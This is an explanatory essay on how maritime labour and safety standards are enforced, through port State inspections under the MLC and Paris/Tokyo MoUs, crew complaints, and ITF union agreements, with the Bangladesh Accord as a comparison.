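European port States first planned to coordinate their inspections because of working conditions on ships. In 1978, according to a short history by the Paris MoU, several western European maritime authorities drew up the Hague Memorandum, which dealt mainly with crews' living and working conditions under a 1976 ILO treaty.

On 16 March 1978, just before the memorandum took effect, the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and broke up. It spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil, according to Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a page on the origins of port State control. The page lists steering gear failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management as causes. The oil landed on French beaches, although Liberia, as the flag State, had the first duty to prevent such failings.

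The public outcry led to a wider agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Ministers from 14 European countries met in December 1980, and the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control took effect on 1 July 1982. Shipowners and classification societies were very sceptical at first, according to the Dutch trade magazine SWZ Maritime.

The memorandum commits 27 national authorities to enforce existing IMO and ILO treaties in a common way, without setting new standards for ships. The 27 exclude Russia, whose membership the others suspended in 2022. The authorities must also record their inspection results in one database, so an officer in Antwerp can see what a colleague in Lisbon found a month earlier and need not repeat the work. Common rules also make it harder for a port to attract ships by being lenient.

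Other regions copied the model, and there are now nine such agreements. The United States runs its own system. The Tokyo MOU, the largest by number of inspections, began in 1994 and covers 22 authorities around the Pacific. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows that the authorities share the work unequally. China carried out 9,894 of the region's 35,546 inspections in 2025. The Marshall Islands, which has one of the world's three largest ship registers, carried out 12, and Vanuatu carried out 4, though few foreign ships call at either.

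### What an officer may do under the MLC

When the *Marit*, a Liberian-flagged bulk carrier, arrives in Rotterdam, a Dutch officer may come aboard and ask for its maritime labour certificate and the attached declaration. Regulation 5.2.1 of the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention requires the Netherlands to accept both as prima facie evidence of compliance, which means they are sufficient unless other evidence contradicts them. If the papers are in order and nothing else looks wrong, the labour inspection ends there.

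The officer may go further on any of four grounds:

1. The documents are missing, invalid, incomplete or falsely maintained.
2. There are "clear grounds" for believing that conditions on board break the MLC.
3. There are reasonable grounds to believe that the ship changed flag to avoid the MLC.
4. Someone has complained about specific conditions on board.

The MLC doesn't define "clear grounds". Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025) notes that in safety inspections they can include a crew that does not know essential shipboard procedures. On the *Marit*, they might be a filthy galley, or work records that show every sailor resting at exactly the same hours in port and at sea. Officers have a fair chance of noticing such things, because they usually walk through the ship on the same visit to inspect it under the safety treaties.

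The third ground concerns changes of flag, which are common among ships that are detained repeatedly. The Tokyo MOU lists ships that its members have detained at least three times in twelve months. Of the 52 ships listed in 2025, 20 appeared under more than one flag. One, the *Primrose 6969*, appeared under the flags of Belize, Panama and Tanzania. Registries may have expelled some of these ships, so a new flag alone doesn't prove that the owner was avoiding the rules.

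The officer can usually choose whether to carry out the more detailed inspection, but must do so if the suspected conditions could be a clear hazard to the crew or if there are grounds to believe that the breach is serious. The inspection normally covers the same matters as the flag State's certificate. After a complaint, it generally covers only what the complaint alleges, unless the officer finds clear grounds to inspect the other matters.

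Suppose the officer finds that the *Marit*'s crew has not been paid for three months and that several cabin lights are broken. The officer must report both faults to the master at once and set deadlines for correcting them. If the officer considers the faults significant, he or she must also tell the shipowners' and seafarers' organisations in the Netherlands. The officer may also inform Liberia and the next port of call, which can then check whether the owner has met the deadlines.

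The port State must detain a ship when conditions are clearly hazardous to the crew's safety, health or security, or when the breach is serious or repeated. Three months without wages would probably count as a serious breach, while the broken lights would not. Under a non-mandatory Guideline, it may take several faults in cabins or catering to make a serious breach if none threatens anyone's health.

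A port State must detain a ship if a fault amounts to a repeated breach, even if the owner made repairs in between. This covers owners who repair each fault and then let it return, a gap left by the rules on withdrawing certificates.

An officer who detains the ship must immediately notify Liberia, invite it to send a representative and set a deadline for its reply. The ship may leave once the owner has corrected the faults that justified the detention, or once the officer has accepted a plan to correct them and is satisfied that the owner will carry it out quickly. A plan is useful when, for example, a spare part will take a week to arrive. For unpaid wages, the officer would be wise to insist on payment before departure, because a promise is much harder to enforce once the ship has left.

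Even at low charter rates of $10,000 to $18,000 a day, a five-day detention would cost the *Marit*'s owner $50,000 to $90,000, before repairs. The MLC therefore requires port States to compensate owners for undue delay and to make every effort to avoid it, but the owner has to prove that the delay was undue.

The weak point in this procedure is the initial presumption that a certified ship meets the standards. A certificate from a negligent registry has the same legal weight as one from a careful registry until an officer finds a reason to doubt it. Without the presumption, however, officers would have to repeat the flag State's whole inspection in every port, and they would inspect far fewer ships.

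### Ships from States outside the treaty

Article V of the MLC requires port States to ensure that ships from non-ratifying States do not receive "more favourable treatment" than ships from ratifying ones. A treaty cannot bind a State that has not joined it, but a ship in Rotterdam is in Dutch territory, so the Netherlands may set conditions for using its ports.

This rule stops owners from escaping port inspections under the MLC by choosing a flag outside the treaty. Ships under such a flag must meet the same standards and are more likely to face a full inspection, because a non-ratifying State cannot issue a maritime labour certificate, which the officer would have to accept as prima facie evidence of compliance. An owner may respond by asking the flag State to ratify or by moving to the flag of a State that has.

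*Live broadcast training on the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2020), a course document from the EU's maritime safety agency (EMSA), states that the clause "triggered new ratifications". It gives no figures, and governments had other reasons to ratify, but the claim is plausible for open registries, which lose customers when their ships are delayed. The clause has less effect on a State whose ships rarely sail abroad. It also requires only equal treatment, so a port that inspects hardly any ships complies with it.

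### Choosing ships by risk

No port State can inspect every visiting ship thoroughly. The Paris MoU's members give each ship a risk profile based on its type and age, its past faults and detentions, and the records of its flag, recognized organization and managing company. A high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after ten to twelve months, and a low-risk ship after two to three years.

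Once that period ends, the ship becomes "Priority I", and Paris MoU members commit to inspecting every such ship that calls, according to *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. A serious event such as a collision can move a ship into this group early. Under the Tokyo MOU, which uses similar profiles, high-risk ships accounted for 41 per cent of inspections in 2025 and low-risk ships for 13 per cent.

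The system rewards good owners with fewer interruptions and directs officers to the ships most likely to be in poor condition. A Survitec study, reported in The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*, found that a ship's age is the strongest single predictor of detention in every region, and that the risk rises sharply at 15 years and again at 20. Survitec sells safety equipment to shipowners, but its finding on age is hardly controversial.

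Officers concentrate on risky ships, so the detention rate among inspected ships does not measure the share of the whole fleet that is unfit to sail. The rate could also change if officers chose ships differently, even if the ships themselves stayed the same.

### Refusal of access

Some owners treat detentions as an ordinary business expense, so the Paris MoU's members can also ban a ship from their ports. The MoU's Black and Grey Lists rank flags by how often officers detain their ships. Under the present rules, members ban a ship with a Black List flag after its third detention in 36 months, and one with a Grey List flag after its third in 24 months. A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least twelve. Members can also ban a ship that leaves port despite a detention order, or that never reaches the repair yard they released it to sail to.

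The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 45 bans from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 involved ships that failed to go to the agreed repair yard, and one involved a ship that sailed despite a detention order. Bans rose from 11 in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, still very few compared with more than 16,000 inspections a year.

Six of the bans for repeated detentions were on Panamanian ships. Panama is now on the White List, so a third detention no longer leads to a ban for its ships, but a ship flying Togo's flag with the same record would still be banned. This difference is hard to justify if the purpose is to keep out dangerous ships, though it gives owners a reason to prefer a well-ranked flag.

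### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

The lists cover every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. The current lists apply from 1 July 2026 to 6 July 2027, when a new method replaces the present one.

Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let N be the number of inspections and p the detention rate that the Paris MoU treats as its yardstick, 7 per cent. A flag whose ships each had a 7 per cent chance of detention would have Np detentions on average, but the actual number would vary by luck. The usual size of that variation, the standard deviation, is √(Np(1 − p)). The Paris MoU therefore places two limits around the expected number:

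Np ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)))

With the factor 1.645, a flag would pass either limit by chance alone only about one time in twenty. The 0.5 corrects for detentions being counted in whole numbers.

For a flag with 100 inspections, the calculation runs:

1. The expected number of detentions is 100 × 0.07 = 7.
2. The standard deviation is √(7 × 0.93) ≈ 2.55.
3. The margin is 0.5 + 1.645 × 2.55 ≈ 4.7.
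4. The limits are 7 + 4.7 = 11.7 and 7 − 4.7 = 2.3.

The flag goes on the Black List with 12 or more detentions, on the White List with two or fewer, and on the Grey List with anything in between.

The Paris MoU also measures how far each flag is from the limits by raising or lowering the yardstick in steps of three percentage points. Cameroon has the worst score, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections, and would exceed the upper limit even if the yardstick were 25 per cent.

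The current lists contain 40 White, 19 Grey and 10 Black flags. The Paris MoU describes White flags as significantly better than average, but this is true only if the average detention rate is taken to be 7 per cent. The actual rate from 2023 to 2025 was about 4 per cent. Panama and Liberia are on the White List with higher rates than that, at 5.9 and 4.4 per cent.

### What happens to a small flag

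With 30 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 2.1 and the limits are about 4.9 and −0.7. Because detentions cannot fall below zero, a flag with so few inspections could never reach the White List by the formula alone. It needs at least 50 inspections to qualify with no detentions, and at least 73 to qualify with one.

The Paris MoU evidently makes an exception for flag States with no detentions. Its *White List* (2026) includes Poland and Canada, which had no detentions in 43 and 35 inspections respectively. India had one detention in 45 inspections and is on the Grey List. Its detention rate of 2.2 per cent is about half of Liberia's.

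There is a statistical reason for this, although it looks unfair to India. A flag whose ships had a 7 per cent chance of detention at each inspection would have at most one detention in 45 inspections about 17 per cent of the time, so India's record could easily be luck. Luck can hardly explain Liberia's rate, which is far below 7 per cent over 6,319 inspections. The same reasoning makes the exception for flags with no detentions harder to defend, because a flag with a 7 per cent chance of detention would also have none in 30 inspections about 11 per cent of the time.

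Flags with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed, and their ships cannot qualify as low-risk. Kuwait had 26 inspections and no detentions in the Paris region, so it is unlisted there. In the Tokyo region, which uses the same formula, it had 30 inspections and no detentions and is at the top of the best list. A careful owner therefore faces more inspections under a small flag than under Panama's, and small registries with good ships can't easily remove this disadvantage.

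The new method is simpler. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes it for recognized organizations and states that it is consistent with the method for flags. A detention rate below the overall average counts as high performance, a rate at least twice the average counts as low performance, and anything in between counts as medium. If the Paris MoU applied these thresholds to the flag figures for 2023 to 2025, Panama and Liberia would both drop to medium.

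Chance affects simple rates more in small samples. The Paris MoU plans separate criteria for organizations with few inspections, so that one detention cannot put them straight into the lowest group. The Tokyo MOU will adopt the new calculation on 1 January 2028.

### A check on the private inspectors

Port State inspections also serve as a check on the classification societies that certify ships for flag States as recognized organizations. When officers detain a ship, they decide whether the recognized organization was responsible for any of the faults, and the Paris MoU publishes the results for each organization. In 2025, officers detained the ship and held the organization responsible in 8 of 6,078 inspections of ships certified by DNV, 11 of 2,473 for RINA, and 3 of 71 for the Isthmus Bureau of Shipping, a much smaller organization.

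These figures suggest that the large societies are more careful, but their customers may also have newer and better-run ships. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem with prompt, random re-checks, whereas a port inspection may come years after the survey, on a ship that officers picked because it looked risky.

The Paris MoU is changing this procedure as well. In January 2026, officers began linking each serious fault to the certificate that covers it. From July 2027, the fault will count against whichever organization issued or endorsed that certificate. This spares officers a difficult judgement, but it may also penalise an organization for damage that happened long after its survey.

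### What inspectors found in 2025

The two largest agreements publish comparable annual figures:

| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detentions per 100 inspections | 4.18 | 3.53 |
| All recorded faults | 51,797 | 90,168 |
| Faults in working and living conditions | 10,734 | 9,108 |
| Of these, in conditions of employment | 1,230 | 348 |

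Labour faults made up about a fifth of all faults in the Paris region and a tenth in the Tokyo region. In both, the largest group concerned health protection, medical care and social security, followed by accommodation and food. Conditions of employment, which include contracts, wages and hours of rest, accounted for far fewer faults. Officers probably find it easier to notice an unguarded machine or a dirty galley than unpaid wages.

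In late 2024, the Paris MoU's members ran a three-month campaign to check wages and contracts more closely. They inspected 3,863 ships and detained 30, or 0.78 per cent, for faults in these areas. The Paris MoU concluded that shipowners were applying the rules on wages and contracts well. This is encouraging, though payroll records can mislead an inspector.

The Paris MoU's detention rate has risen for two years and is well above the 3 per cent of 2019. The organisation found no single type of fault behind the increase. Survitec calculates that detentions worldwide rose by about 70 per cent in five years, but its comparison starts during the pandemic, when inspections and detentions were unusually low. The Tokyo MOU's members, for example, recorded 1,255 detentions in 2025, which is more than double the 526 in 2021 but only 28 per cent above the 983 in 2019.

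### Uneven inspectors

A flag's rating can vary widely between regions. Vietnam is on the Paris MoU's Black List, with 9 detentions in 44 inspections, but on the Tokyo MOU's best list, with 96 detentions in 2,470 inspections. The Netherlands is ninth on the Paris White List but in the middle group in Tokyo. Sierra Leone is on the Paris Grey List and in the lowest group in Tokyo.

A flag's inspection results may differ between regions because different ships sail in each. The few Vietnamese ships that sail to Europe, for example, may not resemble the many that trade around Asia. Officers might also be more lenient towards flags from their own region, but this explanation is no more likely, and it does not fit Japanese ships, which do better in Europe than in Asia.

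The labour figures are harder to explain in this way. Officers in the Paris region recorded about 3.1 faults of all kinds per inspection, fairly close to the 2.5 or so recorded in the Tokyo region. But they recorded nearly eight times as many faults per inspection in conditions of employment. The two agreements may classify some faults differently, but it seems likely that many officers in the Tokyo region look less closely at contracts and wages.

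Detention rates vary even more widely elsewhere. The Black Sea agreement's rate was 6.8 per cent in 2025, while the American rate was 0.85 per cent, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). The Black Sea has many old freighters, and authorities may calculate their rates differently, so the gap does not directly measure strictness. Still, it means that an owner cannot easily predict what the same ship will face in the next port.

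### Short visits and ships that stay away

A container ship may spend less than a day in port, and an officer has to examine its papers, equipment and living quarters while the crew is busy with cargo. Interviews about wages or rest are easy to cut short. Authorities can postpone some inspections. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for revising EU law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271*, would let a State postpone inspecting a priority ship if the inspection could take place at a later call within 15 days. Postponement helps with ferries and regular services, but less with a ship that visits Europe once a year.

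Short visits also make officers more dependent on documents. In a 2025 campaign on ballast water treatment systems, the Paris MoU's members found that plans and certificates were mostly in order, but the equipment often didn't work properly or the crew didn't know how to use it. The same could easily be true of a shipowner's procedures for wages or complaints.

Port States can inspect only ships that enter their ports. The Paris MoU (2026) acknowledged this limit at its committee meeting in May, when members discussed ships that deliberately avoid their ports. Some of these ships, including tankers that evade sanctions, pass close to European coasts on their way elsewhere. Their crews may work in the worst conditions, but port officers in the region cannot check their contracts.

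A ban can also push a substandard ship into another region. *Ranking Flag States from Best to Worst* (Schuler, 2021) reports that the general cargo ship *Skylark 1*, which had moved from Palau's flag to that of Comoros, lost access to the Paris region after a detention in May 2020. Such a ban protects European ports, but the owner can still trade wherever authorities don't apply it. The regional agreements share some inspection results, but none has to enforce another's bans, and the link between the Paris and Tokyo databases is currently suspended.

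## Workers and unions as enforcers

Crew members live on a ship for months, and they know whether their full wages reached the bank and how long they slept last night. An inspector, who may be aboard for only a few hours, struggles to learn this from documents. When crew members complain, officials learn which ship to board and what to look for.

Australian figures suggest how much workers' complaints add to routine inspections. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's (AMSA) *Maritime Labour Convention Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 169 complaints about working and living conditions. One complaint can raise several concerns, and 58 per cent of all concerns were about conditions of employment, chiefly hours of rest, wages and contracts. Only 9 per cent of the 1,185 labour faults that Australian officers recorded on foreign ships that year were in the same category. Most of the others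 concerned health, safety, cabins and food. AMSA classed nearly a quarter of the complaints as unsubstantiated. But the 9 per cent includes faults that officers found because somebody had complained, so routine inspections probably found even fewer faults in conditions of employment.

In June 2025 a sailor on the *Seacon Yokohama* complained to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) about unpaid wages and too little rest. The company's records showed that it had paid everyone in full, but the crew's bank statements showed much smaller sums. A crewing agent had forged bank documents and taken unauthorised deductions, and some of the crew had paid illegal fees to get their jobs. AMSA detained the ship.

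### Complaining on board and ashore

Under the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention, flag States must require every ship to have a complaints procedure. A non-mandatory Guideline describes the usual route, in which the seafarer goes to a superior officer, then to the master, and finally to the shipowner. But a seafarer may go straight to the master or to an outside authority, and may bring someone along for support. Everyone on board must receive a copy of the procedure, with contact details for the authorities in the flag State and in their own country. The procedure must also name someone on the ship who can give confidential, impartial advice.

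Suppose a sailor on the *Marit*, the Liberian-flagged bulk carrier, has not received his overtime pay and complains to a Dutch officer in Rotterdam. The officer then works through these steps:

1. The officer makes an initial investigation and, where appropriate, checks whether the sailor has tried the on-board procedure.
2. Where appropriate, the officer tries to settle the matter on the ship.
3. If the investigation reveals a serious or repeated breach, or a clear hazard to the crew, the officer detains the ship.
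4. If the breach is less serious and remains unresolved, the officer asks Liberia for advice and a corrective plan by a set deadline.
5. If that doesn't work either, the Netherlands sends the officer's report to the ILO's Director-General, with any reply from Liberia, and informs the Dutch shipowners' and seafarers' organisations.

The fifth step puts the case on record but doesn't get the sailor his money.

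A separate rule allows people who are not on the ship to complain. A complaint from a union, a professional body, an association or anyone else with an interest in the ship's safety, including hazards to its crew, can give an officer grounds for a more detailed inspection. A chaplain or union official can therefore complain in their own name when a sailor is afraid to. In Australia in 2025, 102 complaints came directly from seafarers, 22 from the ITF or its Australian affiliate, 13 from welfare groups and 5 from families or friends.

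The port State must take "appropriate steps" to keep seafarers' complaints confidential. This is feasible when the complaint is about rotten food, which anyone on board could have reported, but much harder when a seafarer claims his own overtime pay, since the officer can hardly investigate without revealing who he is. The Guideline advises officers to hear the master and the shipowner, and to send individual grievances back to the on-board procedure unless there is a good reason not to, such as fear of reprisal.

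The MLC also requires flag States to prohibit and penalise victimization, which it defines as any adverse action by anyone against a seafarer for lodging a complaint, unless the complaint is "manifestly vexatious or maliciously made". The definition is broad enough to cover a master who gives the complainant the worst shifts, as well as an owner who dismisses him.

### Why seafarers stay silent

Most seafarers work under contracts that last for a single tour of duty. An owner can get rid of a seafarer who complains by waiting for the contract to end and not offering another. This may well count as victimization, but the seafarer would have to prove why a crewing agency didn't call back, and agencies don't have to give reasons. Staff at AI companies who report risks face a similar problem if they depend on the same few employers for their next job.

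Agencies can also warn each other about troublesome crew, although the MLC forbids blacklists. Maritime Professional's *Manning Agency Blacklisting Blights Seafarers* (2012) reprints a letter in which a seafarers' charity reported that port chaplains met a "palpable fear of being blacklisted". The letter predates the MLC's entry into force, and charities mostly meet crews in difficulty, but more recent research is consistent with it. Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* links widespread under-reporting of problems on board to precarious contracts. The University of Winchester's *Breaking the silence on shipping's sexual offences* describes a survey in which 49 participants said they had experienced sexual assault at sea in the past five years. Most incidents in the survey went unreported.

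Shipboard tradition makes it harder for seafarers to press for safety standards. *Representation of seafarers’ occupational safety and health* notes that the margin has historically been narrow between speaking up for the crew's safety and behaviour that officers might regard as mutinous.

Fear may not be the main obstacle to every kind of complaint. When IHRB examined why seafarers didn't report illegal recruitment fees, 40 per cent said they didn't know where to report them, 37 per cent believed it wouldn't help, and only 15 per cent said they were afraid. The Mission to Seafarers' *Navigating towards fairer seas* found that 35.7 per cent of seafarers surveyed didn't know how to complain about such fees and related abuses. People may be more afraid to accuse a master they have to live with than an agent ashore, so these figures probably understate the fear on board. Still, they suggest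 that better information and evidence that complaints get results would help.

Two sister ships in the Croatian port of Rijeka illustrate the second point. An ITF inspector found by chance that the master of the *Kostas* was keeping double accounts, and that the crew were earning just under half their contracted wages. The company paid them $18,413 the next day. When the *Talos* arrived soon afterwards, its crew had heard the news and complained immediately. Its master had replaced their contracts to hide the same fraud, but some of the crew had kept copies of the originals.

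Australia's reputation seems to have a similar effect. In 2025, AMSA received 26 complaints from ships outside its waters, although it could usually do little more than refer them to the flag State or the next port. Total complaints have nearly halved since the pandemic peak of 320 in 2020. Conditions may have improved, or fewer people may be willing to complain.

### The *Wooyang Venus*

On 29 October 2026, AMSA inspectors boarded the *Wooyang Venus*, a Marshall Islands-flagged bulk carrier with South Korean managers, at Newcastle in New South Wales. They were acting on a complaint made under the MLC by a person AMSA has not named. They found that someone had falsified the crew's records of work and rest to hide excessive hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australia Bans Bulker After Finding Falsified Crew Work Records* (2026).

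AMSA had detained the ship twice before, in December 2023 and August 2026, and false records had contributed both times. AMSA's *Case Studies* describes the 2023 case, which began with a complaint from the ITF about food, rest and bullying. Inspectors confirmed that the food was poor and the records were false, and found evidence that the master had physically assaulted a seafarer. To get the ship released, the company submitted a plan to send home a crew member who had asked to leave, set up a catering committee, send its fleet instructions on handling complaints, and teach crews to keep accurate records of their hours. AMSA accepted the plan.

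Less than three years later, officers found the same kind of fraud twice within about three months. The 2023 plan dealt with record-keeping but, as AMSA describes it, included no extra crew. If a ship has too few people for the work, a circular about honest records won't give them more rest. Understaffing may not have been the problem here, since AMSA has not published the size of the crew, but the possibility is a good reason to ask for more than training when an owner falsifies records.

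This time AMSA banned the ship from Australian ports for 90 days (AMSA 2026). It had left for Korea on 31 October. A round trip between Newcastle and Korea takes well over a month, so the owner may lose about two Australian cargoes. The ship can still work elsewhere. This was AMSA's fourth ban of 2026, and the other three were for underpaying crews.

Without a complaint, AMSA might not have boarded the ship again so soon after the August detention. But after three rounds of enforcement, the crew still did not have reliable hours of rest. A complaint can expose a breach quickly, but a lasting remedy depends on the authorities.

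### The ITF's inspectors and agreements

The ITF relies on its own inspectors as well as public authorities. ITF's *Seafarers’ Bulletin 2026* (2026) reports more than 130 inspectors and other contacts in 109 ports. In 2025 they inspected ships 10,668 times and recovered $60.9 million in unpaid wages. ITF's *Fighting for rights* reports $57.2 million for 2023, from 9,530 inspections. The increase may reflect more inspections or more unpaid crews, so it doesn't show that owners are behaving better.

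ITF inspectors reported problems in 79 per cent of their 2025 inspections. That figure is a poor guide to the average ship, because inspectors often go where crews have asked for help. The largest category of problems, with 3,185 cases, was agreements, and it probably includes ships whose only problem was not having one.

An ITF agreement is a contract between a shipowner and one or more ITF-affiliated unions. It sets wages, leave, sick pay and other conditions, usually above the MLC's minimum, and normally gives union representatives access to the ship. These agreements are meant mainly for ships in open registries, where the crew often come from several countries and no national union can easily bargain for all of them. By the end of 2025 there were 15,985 agreements covering 412,350 seafarers. Unions and nearly 500 employers negotiate many of them through the International Bargaining Forum.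 In June 2025 they agreed on a pay rise of 3.5 per cent for 2026 and another 1.5 per cent for 2027.

ITF inspectors have no public authority. In November 2026 they were refused access to the bulk carrier *Lavender* in Australia, according to ITF (2026). The ITF had received reports of an explosion and oil leaks. One crew member told a representative, "There are problems, but I no talk." The ITF also alleges that the ship used a sham union, one that sells owners cheap agreements so that they can avoid a real union.

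The ITF's leverage comes from other people who can stop a ship or refuse to hire it. Its members include dockworkers' unions, and a ship earns nothing while dockworkers refuse to unload it. Whether they may lawfully refuse depends on the country. British law has long banned such sympathy action, while Nordic law allows more of it.

Port State officers can detain a ship. In September 2025 the crew of the *Sea Moon* contacted an ITF inspector in Busan, who alerted the South Korean authorities. Officers found 21 major faults, and the owner paid $142,666 in overdue wages before the ship left. Seafarers can also ask a court to arrest a ship for unpaid wages, because in most countries their claim attaches to the ship itself and ranks ahead of the bank's mortgage.

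Customers can also put pressure on shipowners. The ITF reports that Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, accepts only ships with ITF agreements or equivalent ones. Owners who want its business therefore have a reason to sign, even if dockers would not refuse to handle their ships.

### What shipowners object to

Shipowners have long complained that the ITF gets signatures by coercion. In 1978 tug crews at Milford Haven in Wales refused to help the Liberian-flagged tanker *Universe Sentinel* leave port until its owner met the ITF's demands. The owner signed and paid, then sued. In 1982 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the owner could recover $6,480 it had paid into the ITF's welfare fund, because it had paid under economic duress.

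The ITF replies that a crew on short contracts has almost no bargaining power, and that an owner can otherwise sail away from any dispute. That is a good argument for pressure over wages, but it is less convincing for payments to the union's own funds, which is the kind of payment the judgment concerned.

Owners also argue that the ITF interferes with their freedom to choose a flag. When the Finnish ferry company Viking Line planned to move the *Rosella* to Estonia's register and hire a cheaper crew, the ITF asked its affiliates not to negotiate with the company. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice held that unions may act to protect jobs and working conditions that are seriously threatened, as long as they do no more than necessary. It added that unions cannot justify a policy of stopping owners from registering ships outside their home country whether or not the move harms workers. The parties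 settled before a national court could apply this test, so it is unclear who would have won.

Another objection is that if every crew costs about the same, owners have less reason to hire Filipinos, Indians and other seafarers from poorer countries, who may be glad to work for less than the ITF's scale. The ITF answers that without the scale, owners would replace each crew with a cheaper one. Both effects are plausible. But Filipino and Indian seafarers have kept a large share of the jobs on ships with agreements, which suggests that the scale is not high enough to shut them out.

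The ITF also has a conflict of interest. It inspects ships, and it benefits when their owners sign agreements because those owners pay contributions that help fund its work. Its inspectors therefore have a reason to find faults, while classification societies have a reason to overlook them. This bias matters less when a port State officer independently checks the facts before detaining a ship, as happened in Busan.

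A case in the ITF's bulletin can be cited both for and against union enforcement. Several North Sea and Baltic ports turned away the *Delight C*, a Liberian-flagged container ship, because it had no union agreement. During the delays a crew member developed severe abdominal pain, and he could not see a doctor until the ship reached Hamburg. The doctor suspected cancer. By then the owner had signed an agreement with Swedish, Danish and German unions, which eventually entitled the seafarer to almost $70,000 in sick pay, wages and other compensation, and he received it. The dispute probably delayed his diagnosis, but without the resulting agreement he would have received very little.

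### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories. An engineer warned that the building was unsafe, and a bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. The next morning factory managers ordered their workers back inside, and some threatened to withhold wages. The building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. The workers had seen the cracks and many didn't want to go in, but they had no union that could back a refusal.

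Social audits of the factories in Rana Plaza had not prevented the building's collapse in 2013. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed a five-year contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, under a neutral chair from the ILO.

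It worked as follows:

1. Each brand disclosed its supplier factories in Bangladesh and paid towards the programme in proportion to its purchases there, up to $500,000 a year.
2. Engineers inspected each factory under a chief safety inspector who worked for neither the brands, the unions nor the factories.
3. The Accord published each inspection report with a repair plan and deadlines. If a building was in immediate danger, the engineers called for its evacuation.
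4. Brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through better prices, loans or direct payments.
5. If a factory refused to make repairs despite warnings, every signatory brand had to stop buying from it.
6. If a union believed that a brand had broken the contract, it could take the case to the steering committee and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

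The Accord also trained safety committees in factories, ran a confidential complaints service and recognised workers' right to refuse unsafe work.

The fifth step gave factories a strong incentive to comply. A factory that fails one buyer's social audit can look for another buyer, but under the Accord it stood to lose most of its European customers at once. The sixth step let unions enforce the agreement against the brands, which had more money than the factories and could not easily disappear. An ITF agreement, by contrast, binds the shipowner, who may own a single ship through a shell company. The nearest equivalents to the brands at sea are the charterers and cargo owners, most of whom have made no such promise to a union.

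### Repairs and arbitrations

By late 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, including lockable exits, overloaded floors and dangerous wiring. Factories had corrected about 85 per cent of the faults from their first inspections when the first contract ended in May 2018, and more than 90 per cent by 2020. They removed locks from exits quickly, but took far longer to strengthen columns or install fire alarms and sprinklers. Most missed their original deadlines, and by 2018 only about one in ten had completed every repair on its first list. The Accord barred well over a hundred uncooperative factories from supplying its member brands.

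The engineers also checked only a limited list of hazards. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed 13 people. The inspections did not cover boilers at the time, and the Accord began including them afterwards.

It is harder to say how much of the progress came from giving unions enforceable rights. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no unions as parties to its contract. When it closed at the end of 2018, it also reported that its factories had completed more than 90 per cent of repairs. The Alliance covered fewer factories, though, and many of them also supplied Accord brands and underwent the same inspections. It also competed with the Accord, which published its results and could take brands to arbitration. The Alliance's record still suggests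 that strict inspections and the threat of losing customers produced much of the progress.

The unions used arbitration twice. In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two global brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor helped make the repairs affordable. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that they could hear the cases. Both brands then settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

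The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential. Because the cases settled, they also never decided how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable, which was probably the vaguest duty in the contract. Even so, few buyers have ever paid as much as $2.3 million for failing to act on the results of a social audit.

### The dispute in Bangladesh and the successor agreements

Factory owners objected that the Accord's contract gave them duties but no vote. They had to pay for most repairs up front, while many brands kept pressing for lower prices. An owner who thought the engineers had made a mistake could lose nearly all his customers before a court heard the case. These are serious complaints, and the brands' duty to make repairs affordable only partly addressed them.

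The government objected that foreign companies and unions were doing a national regulator's job. It wanted its own inspectors to take over, but factories under the government's programme had made repairs much more slowly. After a factory owner sued, the High Court in Dhaka ordered the Accord to stop work in 2018. The Accord appealed, and in May 2019 the Supreme Court accepted a compromise between the Accord and the factory owners' association.

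Under that compromise, a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections and staff in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners have equal numbers of seats on its board. This gave the owners a voice they had lacked but cut the unions' share of seats from half to a third, so brands and owners together can now outvote the unions.

The brands' legal promises needed a separate contract, the International Accord, which took effect in September 2021. It kept binding arbitration between unions and brands and required brands to support the Council's inspections. A new version began in November 2023, can run for up to six years, and allows the signatories to extend the programme to other countries. They have done so in Pakistan, where a certified factory in Karachi burned in 2012. Engineers there now inspect several hundred factories and textile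 mills. In both Pakistan and Bangladesh, a factory that sells only to brands outside the agreement has no such inspections, and its workers have no union contract to invoke.

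## Compliance on paper and compliance in fact

Crew complaints and union inspections regularly expose breaches on ships whose papers are in order. People use "compliance" to mean that a ship holds a valid certificate, that it passes an inspection, or that its crew actually have decent conditions, with full wages, enough sleep, proper food and a way home when their contracts end.

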